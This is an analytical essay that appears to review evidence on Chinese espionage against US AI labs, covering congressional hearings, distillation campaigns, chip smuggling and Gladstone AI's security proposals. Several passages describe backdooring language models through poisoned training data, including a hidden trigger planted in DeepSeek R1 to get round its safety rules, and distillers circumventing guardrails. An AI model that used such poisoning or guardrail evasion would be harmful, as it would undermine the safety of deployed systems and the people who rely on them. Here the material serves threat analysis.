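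On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory with more detail. It names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies found that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

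This is much better evidence than anything public about stolen weights. Three government agencies identified the companies and the models, and their account matches what several competing labs had already reported. It would be surprising if the labs had all invented the same pattern, although they have a commercial interest in portraying their Chinese rivals as copycats and may have supplied some of the agencies' information.

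The agencies are less definite about the Chinese government's role, writing that it was probably aware of the companies' actions, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). It may have known about those actions without ordering them.

It is also unclear how much the companies gained. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, quotes the advisory's conclusion that distillation is "not a supplement" to these companies' development of models "but the critical core of it". The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better measures of effort than of benefit. Mahmood concedes that the benefit is hard to estimate, but argues that independent innovation would be very unlikely to keep Chinese models so consistently a few months behind American ones. Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four to fourteen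 months, which is less consistent than he suggests. A persistent chip shortage could also keep Chinese models consistently behind.

### Why distillation says little about the weights

A company that distils a model uses it as a customer does. Lohn describes this as extracting a model's knowledge through its normal operation. A lab could protect its weights to SL5 and still have its model distilled if it sold access to the public. Stopping every fraudulent account might still leave the weights exposed to theft by an employee.

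The campaigns confirm one step in Gladstone's argument, that Chinese companies want American capabilities badly enough to break the labs' rules on a huge scale. The threat of exposure has not stopped them. They might well accept stolen weights from an intelligence service.

But the use of thousands of fake accounts is also some evidence that these six companies were not regularly receiving stolen weights. A company with a copy of the latest Claude would not need the accounts. It could run the model on its own machines and generate as many answers as its chips allowed, and Anthropic could not monitor it or cut it off. This evidence is weak because the MSS might keep stolen weights to itself, a stolen model would soon be out of date, and Chinese companies are short of chips to run one. It is even weaker evidence against the theft of algorithmic secrets, since a company that knew every American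 training method could still save money by distilling.

The incentive to steal models may be growing. Lohn notes that Anthropic had not released its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, to the public. A company cannot distil a model it cannot use. If labs keep their most powerful models private, a foreign government that wants to know what those models can do has more reason to steal them.

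### The missing cases

As of early December 2026, no government, court or lab appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. Mahmood had every reason to mention such a theft when he described China's methods to Congress in April, but he cited only the insiders in Gladstone's 2025 report for the claim that states regularly steal weights.

Other recent cases did not involve the theft of model weights. Lohn describes a March 2026 leak of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A Chinese attacker misused Anthropic's models to break into other organisations. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have also pursued people accused of smuggling AI chips or servers, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

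How much this silence means depends on how often a theft would become public. Suppose, for illustration, that each theft of weights has an independent 10 per cent chance of having come to light by now. A single theft would then have a 90 per cent chance of still being secret, while ten thefts would have only about a 35 per cent chance of all being secret (0.9¹⁰). Someone who began with even odds between no thefts and ten should now put the chance of ten at about 26 per cent. Someone who began with even odds between no thefts and one should now put the chance of one at about 47 per cent. The silence is therefore stronger evidence against the insiders' claim of regular theft than against the possibility of a single theft.

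That result changes if thefts are harder to discover. If each theft had a 2 per cent chance of exposure, all ten would remain secret about 82 per cent of the time, and the even odds would fall only to 45 per cent. The thefts may also not be independent. A service that had found an unnoticed route into a lab could use it repeatedly, and every theft would stay hidden until somebody discovered that route.

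The known cases suggest that the chance of exposure is low. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 breach, but the public learned of it only fifteen months later, from a newspaper. Google missed Ding's uploads for even longer, though the judge's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Careless thieves are more likely to be caught, so the public cases probably underrepresent professionals.

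But weights are harder to hide than notes. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills a terabyte, and a transfer of that size should stand out if anyone is watching. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Gladstone thought nobody would have noticed, but labs have had strong reasons to watch more closely since then.

Secrecy can explain why there are no confirmed cases, but it is not evidence that thefts have happened, since there would also be no confirmed cases if no state had ever succeeded. Lohn suggests that CISA might be able to order AI companies to report breaches, because state laws in California and New York make only general demands for incident reports. If the labs had a clear duty to report, a lack of reports would at least mean that they had not detected a theft.

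## Congressional commissions, hearings and investigations

Congress can ask the labs about thefts without a new reporting law. A committee can call a lab's head of security to testify or request the company's records, and standing committees can subpoena a company that refuses. Since 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) and several House committees have examined how China acquires American AI. They have gathered considerable evidence about distillation, smuggled chips and the spread of Chinese models, but mostly opinions about the labs' own security. They do not appear to have published any new cases of break-ins.

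### How Congress gathers evidence

At a hearing, members invite a few witnesses, who submit written statements, summarise them aloud in about five minutes each and answer questions. Footnotes let readers trace a witness's claims, but the committee publishes the statement as the witness wrote it, and publication does not turn it into a finding. Much depends on the choice of witnesses. The list for a hearing on 16 April 2026, the House Select Committee on China's *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge* (2026), has three names, all from think tanks and none from a lab. (This is the committee on competition with the CCP, under the name it now uses in press releases.)

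Staff research is slower and usually easier to check. The USCC's analysts write their own papers, and the commission also pays outside researchers for studies. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper on China's open models, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models that developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The figure comes from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

Committees can also request documents from companies, as the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee did in a joint 2026 investigation of Chinese AI models. They sent requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They read the companies' written answers and internal evaluations, and held closed-door discussions with federal agencies, industry and academics. Reading internal records is a stronger method than holding a hearing, because the records may contradict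 what executives say in public. But the committees approached these three companies as users of AI models. They "consulted with" the frontier labs, so each lab could decide what to mention.

The same investigation included classified briefings, and its report has a classified annex. The annex could contain the evidence that Gladstone's public case lacks, or it could be unrelated to lab security. Outside readers cannot tell which, so the annex's existence does not support either side.

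### The USCC's call for a Manhattan Project

The USCC's November 2024 report recommended first that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Mahmood). The recommendation concerns how fast the United States builds AGI, not how well American labs could guard it.

The main objection is that the commission offered little evidence that China was in such a race, and later testimony has strengthened this objection. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Lohn told the USCC itself that China appeared to be running a different race, to spread cheap, good-enough models as widely as possible. But Mahmood cites the US intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment for the view that the CCP hopes to dominate the world in AI by 2030. These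 views are compatible, since a country could dominate the AI market without trying to build AGI first.

Feith points out in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only as long as Soviet spies needed to penetrate the Manhattan Project. A similar government programme for AI would not solve the espionage problem by itself.

### Lohn's testimony to the USCC

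The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission returned to AI on 30 April 2026, at a hearing on how China collects data, from genetic records to phone traffic. The transcript, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), lists seven witnesses, none from Gladstone. Lohn, who leads a small research team at Georgetown University, spoke about AI technology.

Lohn described the American companies that develop AI as often "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage. His examples included Alphabet, which fits poorly because its subsidiary Google was the best-known victim of Operation Aurora, the 2009 Chinese hacking campaign he had just mentioned. The description fits OpenAI and Anthropic better. Lohn did not report inspecting any lab's defences, so this is an expert's judgement about young companies.

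Lohn also said that until recently China had only limited motives to steal AI. His account makes Gladstone's gravest allegation somewhat less likely, since the insiders who said that states were regularly stealing weights spoke to Gladstone between 2022 and early 2024. But Lohn was not responding to them, and an intelligence service may steal things it has no immediate use for.

The new motives he described come mostly from hacking. The company XBow had used AI to beat every human competitor on a leaderboard for finding software flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos had attracted a lot of attention from security specialists. Such companies now hold lists of thousands of newly discovered, unrepaired flaws. A foreign intelligence service that copied one of these lists could use it against other organisations immediately, without running a model or knowing how it was trained. A lab could lose its list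 this way even if the security of its model weights met SL5.

China also has reasons to be wary of a stolen model. Lohn noted that researchers have planted hidden triggers in models using as few as 250 documents. The code that leaked from Anthropic in March 2026 included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product. A government that already worries about the worldview built into foreign AI might hesitate to base its own systems on a stolen American model. Studying the model or using it to attack others would be less risky.

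Lohn wanted specific federal security rules for AI developers, limited to companies that could afford them. California's law offers one possible threshold, annual revenue of at least $500 million. He cited pipelines and railways as a precedent, because their operators have had to follow federal cybersecurity directives under both the Biden and Trump administrations. He also argued that Congress should not give developers public money, energy or relief from regulation without first getting assurances that they can protect their technology. Labs would then have to show how good their defences were, which no American lab had to do for Gladstone.

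Another witness, Joseph Lin of the company Twenty, told the commission that Chinese cyber operations draw on contractors, hackers for hire, brokers who sell access to networks, and commercial technology companies. His account supports Harris and Harris's doubt that a lab can prepare for criminals (SL3) without also preparing for states (SL4).

### The USCC's 2026 report

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its next annual report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), on 18 November 2026. Two chapters cover China's technology ambitions. Chapter 7 covers how China turns data into "assets and ammunition", which was also the theme of the April hearing. Chapter 8 covers China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights". Weights in that phrase are one layer of an industry that China wants to control, whereas Gladstone was concerned that an American lab might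 lose them.

Luong's March staff paper takes a similar approach. Most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge far less than their foreign competitors for high-end products, so more people adopt their models. Those users help improve the models, which attracts more users. This concern is about market share and would remain even if every American lab were perfectly secure.

### DeepSeek and the finding of "highly likely"

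The House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025. The report found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. It also found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, slanted its answers to suit the CCP and appeared to use restricted Nvidia chips. None of these findings concerned AI labs' ability to keep out spies. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the committee wanted stronger export controls and better preparation for surprises in advanced AI.

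The committee's main evidence for distillation, which it later repeated, came from OpenAI. The company had told the committee that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails" to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek's R1 showed similar patterns of reasoning and phrasing. OpenAI was in a good position to notice misuse of its service, but it was also DeepSeek's competitor. The committee also relied on at least one anonymous source, an American AI executive who, Tech Policy Press reports, told the committee that China was only three months behind. That is a smaller gap than any Epoch AI had measured.

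Once the committee had published its judgement, others could cite it as an official finding. In April 2026 Mahmood quoted the phrase "highly likely" back to the committee, which also cited its earlier report in a new one released that day. Mahmood added that independent reporting had corroborated the claim. His footnote cites two news articles, one about OpenAI's own inquiry and one about the accusation by David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, but reporting an accusation does not independently corroborate it.

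Mahmood also noted that DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is some evidence that its training data included ChatGPT's answers, but people had posted many such answers on the web, and DeepSeek has acknowledged probably collecting some of them there. Mahmood says the scale of the distillation was "so substantial" that it caused the confusion, but elsewhere he estimates that DeepSeek's early campaigns produced only a few thousand samples.

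### Chips take priority over lab secrets

On 7 May, weeks after Gladstone's second report, the Washington Times (2025) reported that House lawmakers feared Chinese thieves were taking confidential information from leading labs. At a House Judiciary Committee (2025) hearing that day, Darrell Issa, chair of the subcommittee responsible for intellectual property and AI, attributed China's speed partly to theft, reverse engineering and evasion of export controls. These problems need different remedies, because security measures at a lab can prevent employees from copying files but cannot stop smuggling in countries such as Malaysia.

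A year later the Select Committee put chips first. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026) at the April hearing on China's campaign to "steal America's AI edge" began with chip smuggling, including a case involving $2.5 billion worth of servers. Alperovitch (2026), who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told the committee that "it all comes down to compute" (computing power). His recommendations covered chip exports, chip-making equipment, smuggling and distillation, in that order, and he proposed nothing to protect model weights. If computing power is the main constraint, as he argued, a stolen model would be worth less to a country that lacked the chips to run it widely. But his list reflects only what he thought most urgent, and he gave no evidence that the labs were safe.

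Mahmood gave lab security much more attention. He considered model weights in some respects a more acute weakness than trade secrets, because a thief could use them immediately. He illustrated how seriously one company took the danger by quoting Anthropic's security chief, who said in 2023 that he spent "almost half" of his time thinking about how to protect the file containing the weights. He relied on Gladstone's insiders to show that the protection was nevertheless failing.

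His testimony on sabotage had better support. In 2025 a researcher in the West altered text in public code repositories that he guessed AI companies were using as training data. DeepSeek collected the text, and R1 ended up with a hidden trigger that the researcher could use to get around its safety rules. Another team used only 250 documents to plant backdoors in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the number needed did not grow with model size.

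Mahmood argues that Chinese operatives could do much worse to an American lab. The warning is reasonable, and neither example depends on an anonymous insider. R1 was close to the frontier, so a model's size evidently gives little protection. However, an attacker can poison a public website without recruiting anyone at a lab, so these cases show a weakness in how companies gather training data. They are not evidence that China has penetrated the labs.

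Mahmood also proposed that the NSA simulate state attacks on labs that volunteered, covering everything from data filters to weight storage. These exercises would fill the largest gap in the evidence, since neither Gladstone nor Congress has published a test of a lab's defences by people with state-level skills. However, a lab that expected to do badly might not volunteer.

### *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*

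The House Select Committee on China released its own report on the day of the hearing. The committee's press release, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), gives the report's title as *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. The committee says it uses "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" that includes some conduct existing law does not clearly forbid.

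The first six of the committee's eight findings concern chips or the equipment and services needed to make and use them. The seventh is about distillation, and the eighth is that penalties for violations are too weak. None deals with the theft of weights, although Mahmood told the committee that day that insiders believed states regularly stole them. The committee cites the Google engineer Linwei Ding under the eighth finding as an example of failing deterrence, not to discuss how labs should watch their employees.

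The committee's most original evidence describes the market that gives Chinese users access to American models. A reseller called CloseAI advertises "model distillation training" as a main use of its service and, according to the committee, serves Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Another reseller, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller operators and handles over $1 million of usage a day. Many resellers can start from free software, and programmers have copied or modified two popular relay tools about 11,000 times. Because the committee names the companies and the software, another investigator could check much of this evidence, but could not check most of Gladstone's interviews.

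The committee concludes that every prompt and answer sent through the resellers is accessible to companies that must obey Beijing, because the traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. This goes beyond its evidence, since a network operator can usually see where encrypted traffic is going but cannot read it. The committee may still be right about the danger, because the resellers can read the traffic and Chinese law could compel them to hand it over.

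### The House Intelligence Committee

On 21 July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee heard some of the most direct public testimony about spying on AI labs, at a hearing on new threats 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official under George W. Bush, who said that anyone at China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind because counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American firms.

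This testimony is mainly about the government's failings. Former officials know how agencies set priorities, so McMaster's account of the lost resources deserves weight, even though he left the White House in 2018. His account is consistent with Harris and Harris's complaint that the labs receive no regular threat intelligence. But weak counterintelligence makes a penetration both easier to carry out and harder to discover, and the article mentions no case in which an agency had found a spy at a lab.

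Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, also testified to the committee. He opened with an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which China's army uses a frontier model stolen from "a compromised American AI lab", and he said that pieces of each part of this scenario had already happened. His evidence about the labs was the Ding case, in which Ding did not take a frontier model, and the White House's statement on distillation, a technique that does not copy the model itself.

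He had stronger evidence about electrical equipment. In 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Deye remotely disabled power inverters abroad during a commercial dispute. On 22 July 2026 an ordinary transmission fault in Northern Virginia made data centres switch about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup power within seconds, which disturbed the grid as far away as Chicago. An enemy who controlled enough of that equipment could try to cause the same effect deliberately. The Deye case supports Gladstone's warning about Chinese components better than the television report that Harris and Harris cited does, although it involved a known remote-control function and not secret electronics.

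Feith suggested that the government identify when a start-up's work becomes strategically important and then offer it threat intelligence, a named counterintelligence contact and a voluntary security assessment. He proposed a lasting agreement for frontier labs, which passed that point years ago. The government would help with vetting and investigations, and the labs would meet serious standards for access and monitoring.

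### The joint report on Chinese models

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China issued the report of their joint investigation of Chinese models on 20 November 2026. The Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) listed distillation by Chinese companies as one of the concerns at the start. The Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announced the results, lists possible distillation among the subjects, along with the models' origins, data and training, how companies acquire them, and whether the United States offers a good alternative.

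Four of the five findings concern the adoption of Chinese models, China's strategy for spreading them and the risks of using them. The other, the third, is that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". This finding has a better basis than the 2025 judgement about DeepSeek, because the committees could draw on their own briefings and the September advisory by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, but it still concerns what Chinese companies learn as customers.

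The foreword cites a September 2026 report by an American developer that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could write complete programs for exploiting software flaws, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairmen present this as a danger of freely available Chinese models and do not suggest that Zhipu had stolen Mythos. If rivals can match a secret model in five months, securing its weights gives a lab only a short lead, though five months may be long enough to repair many of the flaws that the model can find.

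### Why attention moved

Congress's shift in focus from spies at the labs to distillation and chips was uneven. The Select Committee was already writing about distillation and chips before Gladstone's second report, and the Intelligence Committee returned to spies at the labs in July 2026. But the committees' own investigations, which carry more weight than a witness's opinion, dealt with chips, distillation and Chinese models.

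The available evidence probably explains much of why committees have examined smuggling, distillation and open Chinese models more than stolen weights. Smuggling leads to indictments, distillation leaves records in a lab's customer accounts, and anyone can download an open Chinese model. A committee investigating stolen weights would have had no public case to start from. Labs also have more reason to talk about distillation than about theft, because a company that reports fraudulent customers appears as a victim, while one that reports a stolen model must explain why its defences failed. OpenAI sent the Select Committee a memo about distillation in February 2026, but did not tell even the FBI about the theft of messages in 2023.

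The committees' silence about stolen weights is therefore poor evidence that the labs are secure, but it does mean Congress has added little to what Gladstone reported on the subject.

### How far the findings are independent of Gladstone

The origins of the main claims before Congress matter more than the number of people who made them, because additional sources strengthen a claim only if they have separate grounds for it. Three independent sources that each doubled the odds of a claim would turn an even chance into odds of 8 to 1, or about 89 per cent. If two of the three were only repeating the first, the odds would be 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent.

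| Claim | Who put it to or before Congress | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| States regularly steal model weights | Mahmood | Gladstone's 2025 report, quoting unnamed insiders |
| A lab's staff call it "the leading Chinese AI lab" | Mahmood | Gladstone's 2025 report, quoting one researcher |
| DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models | Select Committee, Mahmood | Largely OpenAI |
| Three Chinese companies used 24,000 fraudulent accounts | Select Committee, Mahmood | Anthropic |
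| AI companies have little experience of espionage | Lohn | His own judgement |
| American counterintelligence has fallen behind | McMaster | His own judgement |

Mahmood's testimony relies on Gladstone more than its footnotes show. For the phishing emails to OpenAI's staff, he cites the company's own notice, but he repeats Harris and Harris's mistaken name for the attackers, which the notice does not use. He most likely copied the name from them.

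Lohn works in the field himself and his written testimony does not cite Gladstone, so his view that young AI companies are poorly prepared is some independent support for the claim of weak defences. McMaster supports the related claim that the government has done too little to help. Neither supports the further claims that China is already inside the labs or has taken their weights. The claim of regular theft, as made in Congress, traces back to the single sentence in Gladstone's report.

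Mahmood, Alperovitch, Feith and the Select Committee all cited the Ding case in 2026, and so did a former CIA officer who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. All five were describing one employee at one company, so the case is narrower support than it appears. The testimony and report from April predate the judge's decision to overturn Ding's espionage convictions, so they present the case as stronger evidence of Chinese state spying than it now is.

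Mahmood told the Select Committee in April that about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, citing a 2022 count by the think tank MacroPolo. In June, Ro Khanna gave the same committee a figure for researchers "of Chinese origin". He named no source, but his figure probably came from the same count, so it probably doesn't independently confirm Mahmood's. Mahmood used the number to warn about pressure from Beijing, while Khanna used it to praise immigrants. Mahmood also cites the MacroPolo count to support his statement that the vast majority of these researchers are probably Chinese nationals, but where someone studied is an imperfect guide to nationality.

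Some of the same people advise several committees. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), prepared for the Senate Banking Committee in June, addresses export controls, which Feith discussed again before the House Intelligence Committee. This is not improper, since few people know the subject well. But Gladstone's former officials are anonymous, so outsiders cannot rule out that some of them have also briefed Congress or testified before it. If they have, apparent agreement between Gladstone and a committee could come from the same person.

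A former OpenAI researcher has said that internal messages documented a flaw that would have let any employee copy model weights. A committee could get independent evidence by asking OpenAI for those messages, but none appears to have announced such a request.

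## Responses from labs, officials and critics, and what became of the recommendations

Without those messages, readers can compare Gladstone's account only with what the labs have chosen to say in public. They have said very little.

### Statements from the labs and officials

In March 2024, TIME asked OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the first report, and none responded immediately. When The Washington Times asked about Gladstone's findings that June, OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. Google DeepMind said it took security seriously, but its written statement was mostly about safety, which it called "a core element of our work". The company did not say whether a foreign intelligence service could steal its models.

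OpenAI is the only lab quoted in Perrigo's article on the 2025 report. A spokesperson said it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to" but that they "appear outdated", and that a board committee oversaw a rigorous security programme. The spokesperson did not deny that the two flaws once existed. OpenAI had some excuse for being vague about the redacted flaw, but it could have checked its own records for the other.

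A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. The researcher was describing the board in general, not its security committee.

Google, Meta and Anthropic do not appear to have publicly answered the second report directly. Arnold notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly called Chinese industrial espionage a primary concern. This suggests that Anthropic recognises the danger, but it doesn't answer Gladstone's claims.

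The labs' silence is weak evidence of how good their security is. A company with poor security would want to avoid the subject, but so would a well-protected company that did not want to help attackers or argue with anonymous sources. Still, a lab could have said whether outsiders with state-level skills had tested its defences, without publishing the results.

The State Department did not answer TIME's requests for comment in March 2024. In June it told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" officials might consult. It added that people in the field disagreed about the nature and urgency of the risk, and that it would keep working with other agencies. It neither endorsed nor criticised the report, and did not address the claims about lab security.

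### What the 2024 plan proposed

Harris and colleagues wanted the executive branch to act within one to three years, without waiting for Congress. They proposed that it set up an AI Observatory to follow developments, impose interim safeguards on advanced AI developers, create a task force to oversee those safeguards, and control the supply chain for advanced AI. They wanted Congress to later establish criminal and civil liability, define emergency powers, and create a Frontier AI Systems Administration that could make rules and issue licences.

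The plan described two limits on the computing power used for training, according to TIME. A company would need government permission to train and release a model above the lower limit, and training above the higher limit would be illegal. The new agency would set both limits, but the plan suggested it could put the higher one just above the level used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, the leading models of the time.

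Harris and colleagues proposed the "AI breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matched the best existing ones, to help regulators choose limits. Emergency planners would first decide how much warning they needed, and regulators would then set limits that preserved it. The plan's worked example aims for 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. But a thief who copies the weights does not need to train a model, so the 18 months would offer no protection if the labs could not keep their models secure.

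According to TIME, the plan suggested that the agency could explore blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient, in addition to the possible ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. The plan acknowledged that blocking publication of this research might harm the American AI industry and prove unworkable.

### What the 2025 report proposed

Harris and Harris wanted the government to regularly update frontier labs on foreign threats and find a way to declassify useful information quickly. They also wanted the National Security Agency (NSA) to work directly with every frontier lab on its security. The NSA would join private testers in thorough penetration testing, in which friendly experts try to break in.

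Harris and Harris considered the government's existing vetting of staff slow and incomplete. Professionals told them that checks for Top Secret clearance don't use some publicly or commercially available information. One expert said the authorities might not know about a criminal record in one county if the person moved across the country. Harris and Harris thought that good private companies could do the checks better and much faster, and that an executive order could probably make the companies' results count. The objection about ethnic suspicion that Yang put to Congress also applies to the vetting.

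For the most sensitive work, they recommended new sites far from cities, where they thought spies would find it harder to watch or enter and an attack would harm fewer bystanders. They warned, however, that municipal records and freedom of information requests could reveal details of a site. The government could start with small prototypes, such as a single AI chip or a group of eight, and have experts attack them before anyone built at scale, but it would have to accept that some would fail.

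Harris and Harris estimated that protecting a data centre against the cheapest attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000, that would be 0.015 per cent of the cost of a $2 billion building. They expected a full national project to need significantly more than $300 billion a year, the amount the largest cloud companies were about to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Private investors would keep paying to make models more capable, and the government would pay for security, control and oversight.

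The most aggressive proposal is for offensive operations. Harris and Harris argue that the United States would need to delay China's progress towards superintelligence "by any means necessary". They propose that a national project have an offensive counterintelligence team from the start, which would disrupt rival AI projects as well as hunt for spies. Most of the methods are redacted, but in the visible text they suggest exploiting power struggles within the Chinese Communist Party and consider planting backdoors in Chinese models.

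### The charge of alarmism

The 2024 plan's references to extinction and the 2025 report's references to superweapons make both easy to dismiss as alarmist. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies raised a more practical objection, which concerned politics rather than whether the danger was real. He told TIME in 2024 that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs without some outside shock.

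Edouard Harris answered the charge of alarmism by comparing AI development to Russian roulette, telling TIME that surviving one pull of the trigger is no reason to pull it again. He is right that the safety of weak models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe. But anyone can defend any failed prediction of disaster this way, so the comparison does not show how likely disaster is.

The 2025 report by Harris and Harris made a more testable claim, that lab researchers privately believed they were less than a year from AI agents that could automate most software engineering. AI has since taken over much of the programming at leading labs, so this belief was far from absurd. Harris and Harris were more cautious about superintelligence, writing that there was no guarantee it would come soon.

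They also argued that most of the spending would be useful even if superintelligence were decades away, because demand for chips, power and data centres is already huge. They compared it to the fibre-optic cable that companies laid during the dot-com boom, which later carried the modern internet. The comparison is reasonable for ordinary data centres but less convincing for radio shielding, remote locations and intensive vetting, which add costs that most customers would not pay.

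There is a good case for basic security even without superintelligence, because frontier models are already worth stealing. Threat briefings, penetration tests and better access controls would be sensible for any company with such valuable property. The more expensive or dangerous proposals depend much more on predictions about future AI.

### The authors' interests

Gladstone's main customers are officials, and its 2024 plan recommended that the government invest heavily in teaching them about AI, as TIME pointed out. The company could therefore profit if the government followed its advice. In the 2025 report, Harris and Harris repeatedly offer further details privately or in person. Redacting sensitive details is sensible, but officials who want the full argument then have to go to Gladstone.

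Mark Beall, a co-author of the 2024 plan, left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums for campaigning), according to TIME. The group hoped to raise millions of dollars and get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. It did not disclose its funding commitments, so outsiders could not tell whether its donors stood to gain from the laws it wanted. Beall is not an author of the 2025 report.

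The Harris brothers answered doubts about their motives by pointing to their past as technology founders. Jeremie Harris told TIME that they loved Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" philosophy but thought it stopped making sense when the potential harm was so great. Their background makes hostility to the industry less likely, but they still have a financial interest in government work.

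These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't make a claim false. Some of Gladstone's critics have interests too. OpenAI, for example, has an obvious reason to call reports of its security flaws outdated. Such interests are a more serious problem for claims that depend on anonymous interviews.

### Harm to open research

Allen also objected to a ban on publishing powerful models' weights. He accepted that open models make the government's job harder, but asked TIME whether developers would move to Europe, where American law would not apply. His objection is stronger now because Chinese companies publish many of the most popular open models. A US ban would not have stopped them and could have left users with fewer American alternatives.

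Edouard Harris called open source "massively positive for the world" and told TIME that the authors had spent a lot of time looking for another solution. He worried that users could easily and cheaply remove a published model's safety measures. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the company that published it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. This is a strong argument for caution about publishing a dangerous model, though somebody abroad may still publish a similar one.

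In the 2025 report, Harris and Harris welcomed DeepSeek's decision to publish its efficient training techniques, but wrote that American companies "shouldn't return the favor" if they wanted a lasting lead. But a method kept secret from China is also kept from universities and smaller American companies, which might have improved it or found its faults.

### The cost in speed

Harris and Harris acknowledged that security measures slow researchers down. They wrote that losing to China because of excessive security would be just as bad as losing because of theft. They proposed that the private sector, perhaps with public subsidies, develop tools that make highly secure work more convenient, and they thought workable prototypes were possible within 12 months.

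Moving to remote sites could also make it harder to recruit people who enjoy living in San Francisco. Harris and Harris expect many of the best researchers to come anyway because they see their work as a calling, but this is a guess, and these researchers have plenty of other job offers.

Edouard Harris was more dismissive of the worry about speed. In 2024 he told The Washington Times that it was an "illusion" to think skipping security would keep the United States ahead, because China was routinely stealing the results. If he was right, slower work would do little to reduce the US lead, but it is disputed whether theft is already routine.

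A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of theft. Suppose that an American lab is seven months ahead of its Chinese rivals, the average gap that Epoch AI found, and that a successful theft would reduce this lead to zero. Let *p* be the chance of theft with existing security, *q* the chance with better security, and *d* the number of months that better security costs. The lab's expected lead is then 7(1 − *p*) months without the improvements and (7 − *d*)(1 − *q*) with them. The improvements are worthwhile if

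*d* < 7(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

The lab should accept a delay of up to about 2.6 months if better security would reduce the chance of theft from 50 to 20 per cent, but little more than three weeks if it would reduce the chance only from 20 to 10 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out sabotage and the harm that a stolen model could do. It also uses a single delay for all security measures, although simple ones such as limiting access to weights should cause much less delay than moving a lab to the countryside.

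### Offensive operations and the language of a race

The 2024 plan contains a good argument against the 2025 report's approach. Harris and colleagues warned that competition between countries could trigger an arms race and make international conflict more likely. They wanted the United States to build support for safeguards in international law, with an International AI Agency to check that countries complied. A year later, two of them wrote that "the race to superintelligence is already on" and that winning it required delaying China.

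Harris and Harris reject cooperation with China or Russia under present conditions, and say that no national security professional they spoke to took the idea seriously. They cite Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's refusal to discuss its growing nuclear arsenal. They might support an agreement that did not depend on trust, such as one that relied on chips that can report how they are being used, but they think such chips are years away. Their argument against relying on promises is serious, though people who have worked against Chinese and Russian intelligence may be an unusually sceptical group to ask.

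Offensive operations risk retaliation. Harris and Harris acknowledge that the contest could escalate to armed conflict or even nuclear war, although they think mutual sabotage is more likely. They also admit that planting backdoors in Chinese models could cause "runaway escalation". But they argue that the current path is dangerous too, because China will probably respond when an American company comes close to building what it describes as a superweapon.

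That reply shows that restraint has risks, but not that sabotage would reduce them. If Chinese officials discovered an American operation against one of their AI projects, they would have more reason to attack American data centres and to speed up their own work.

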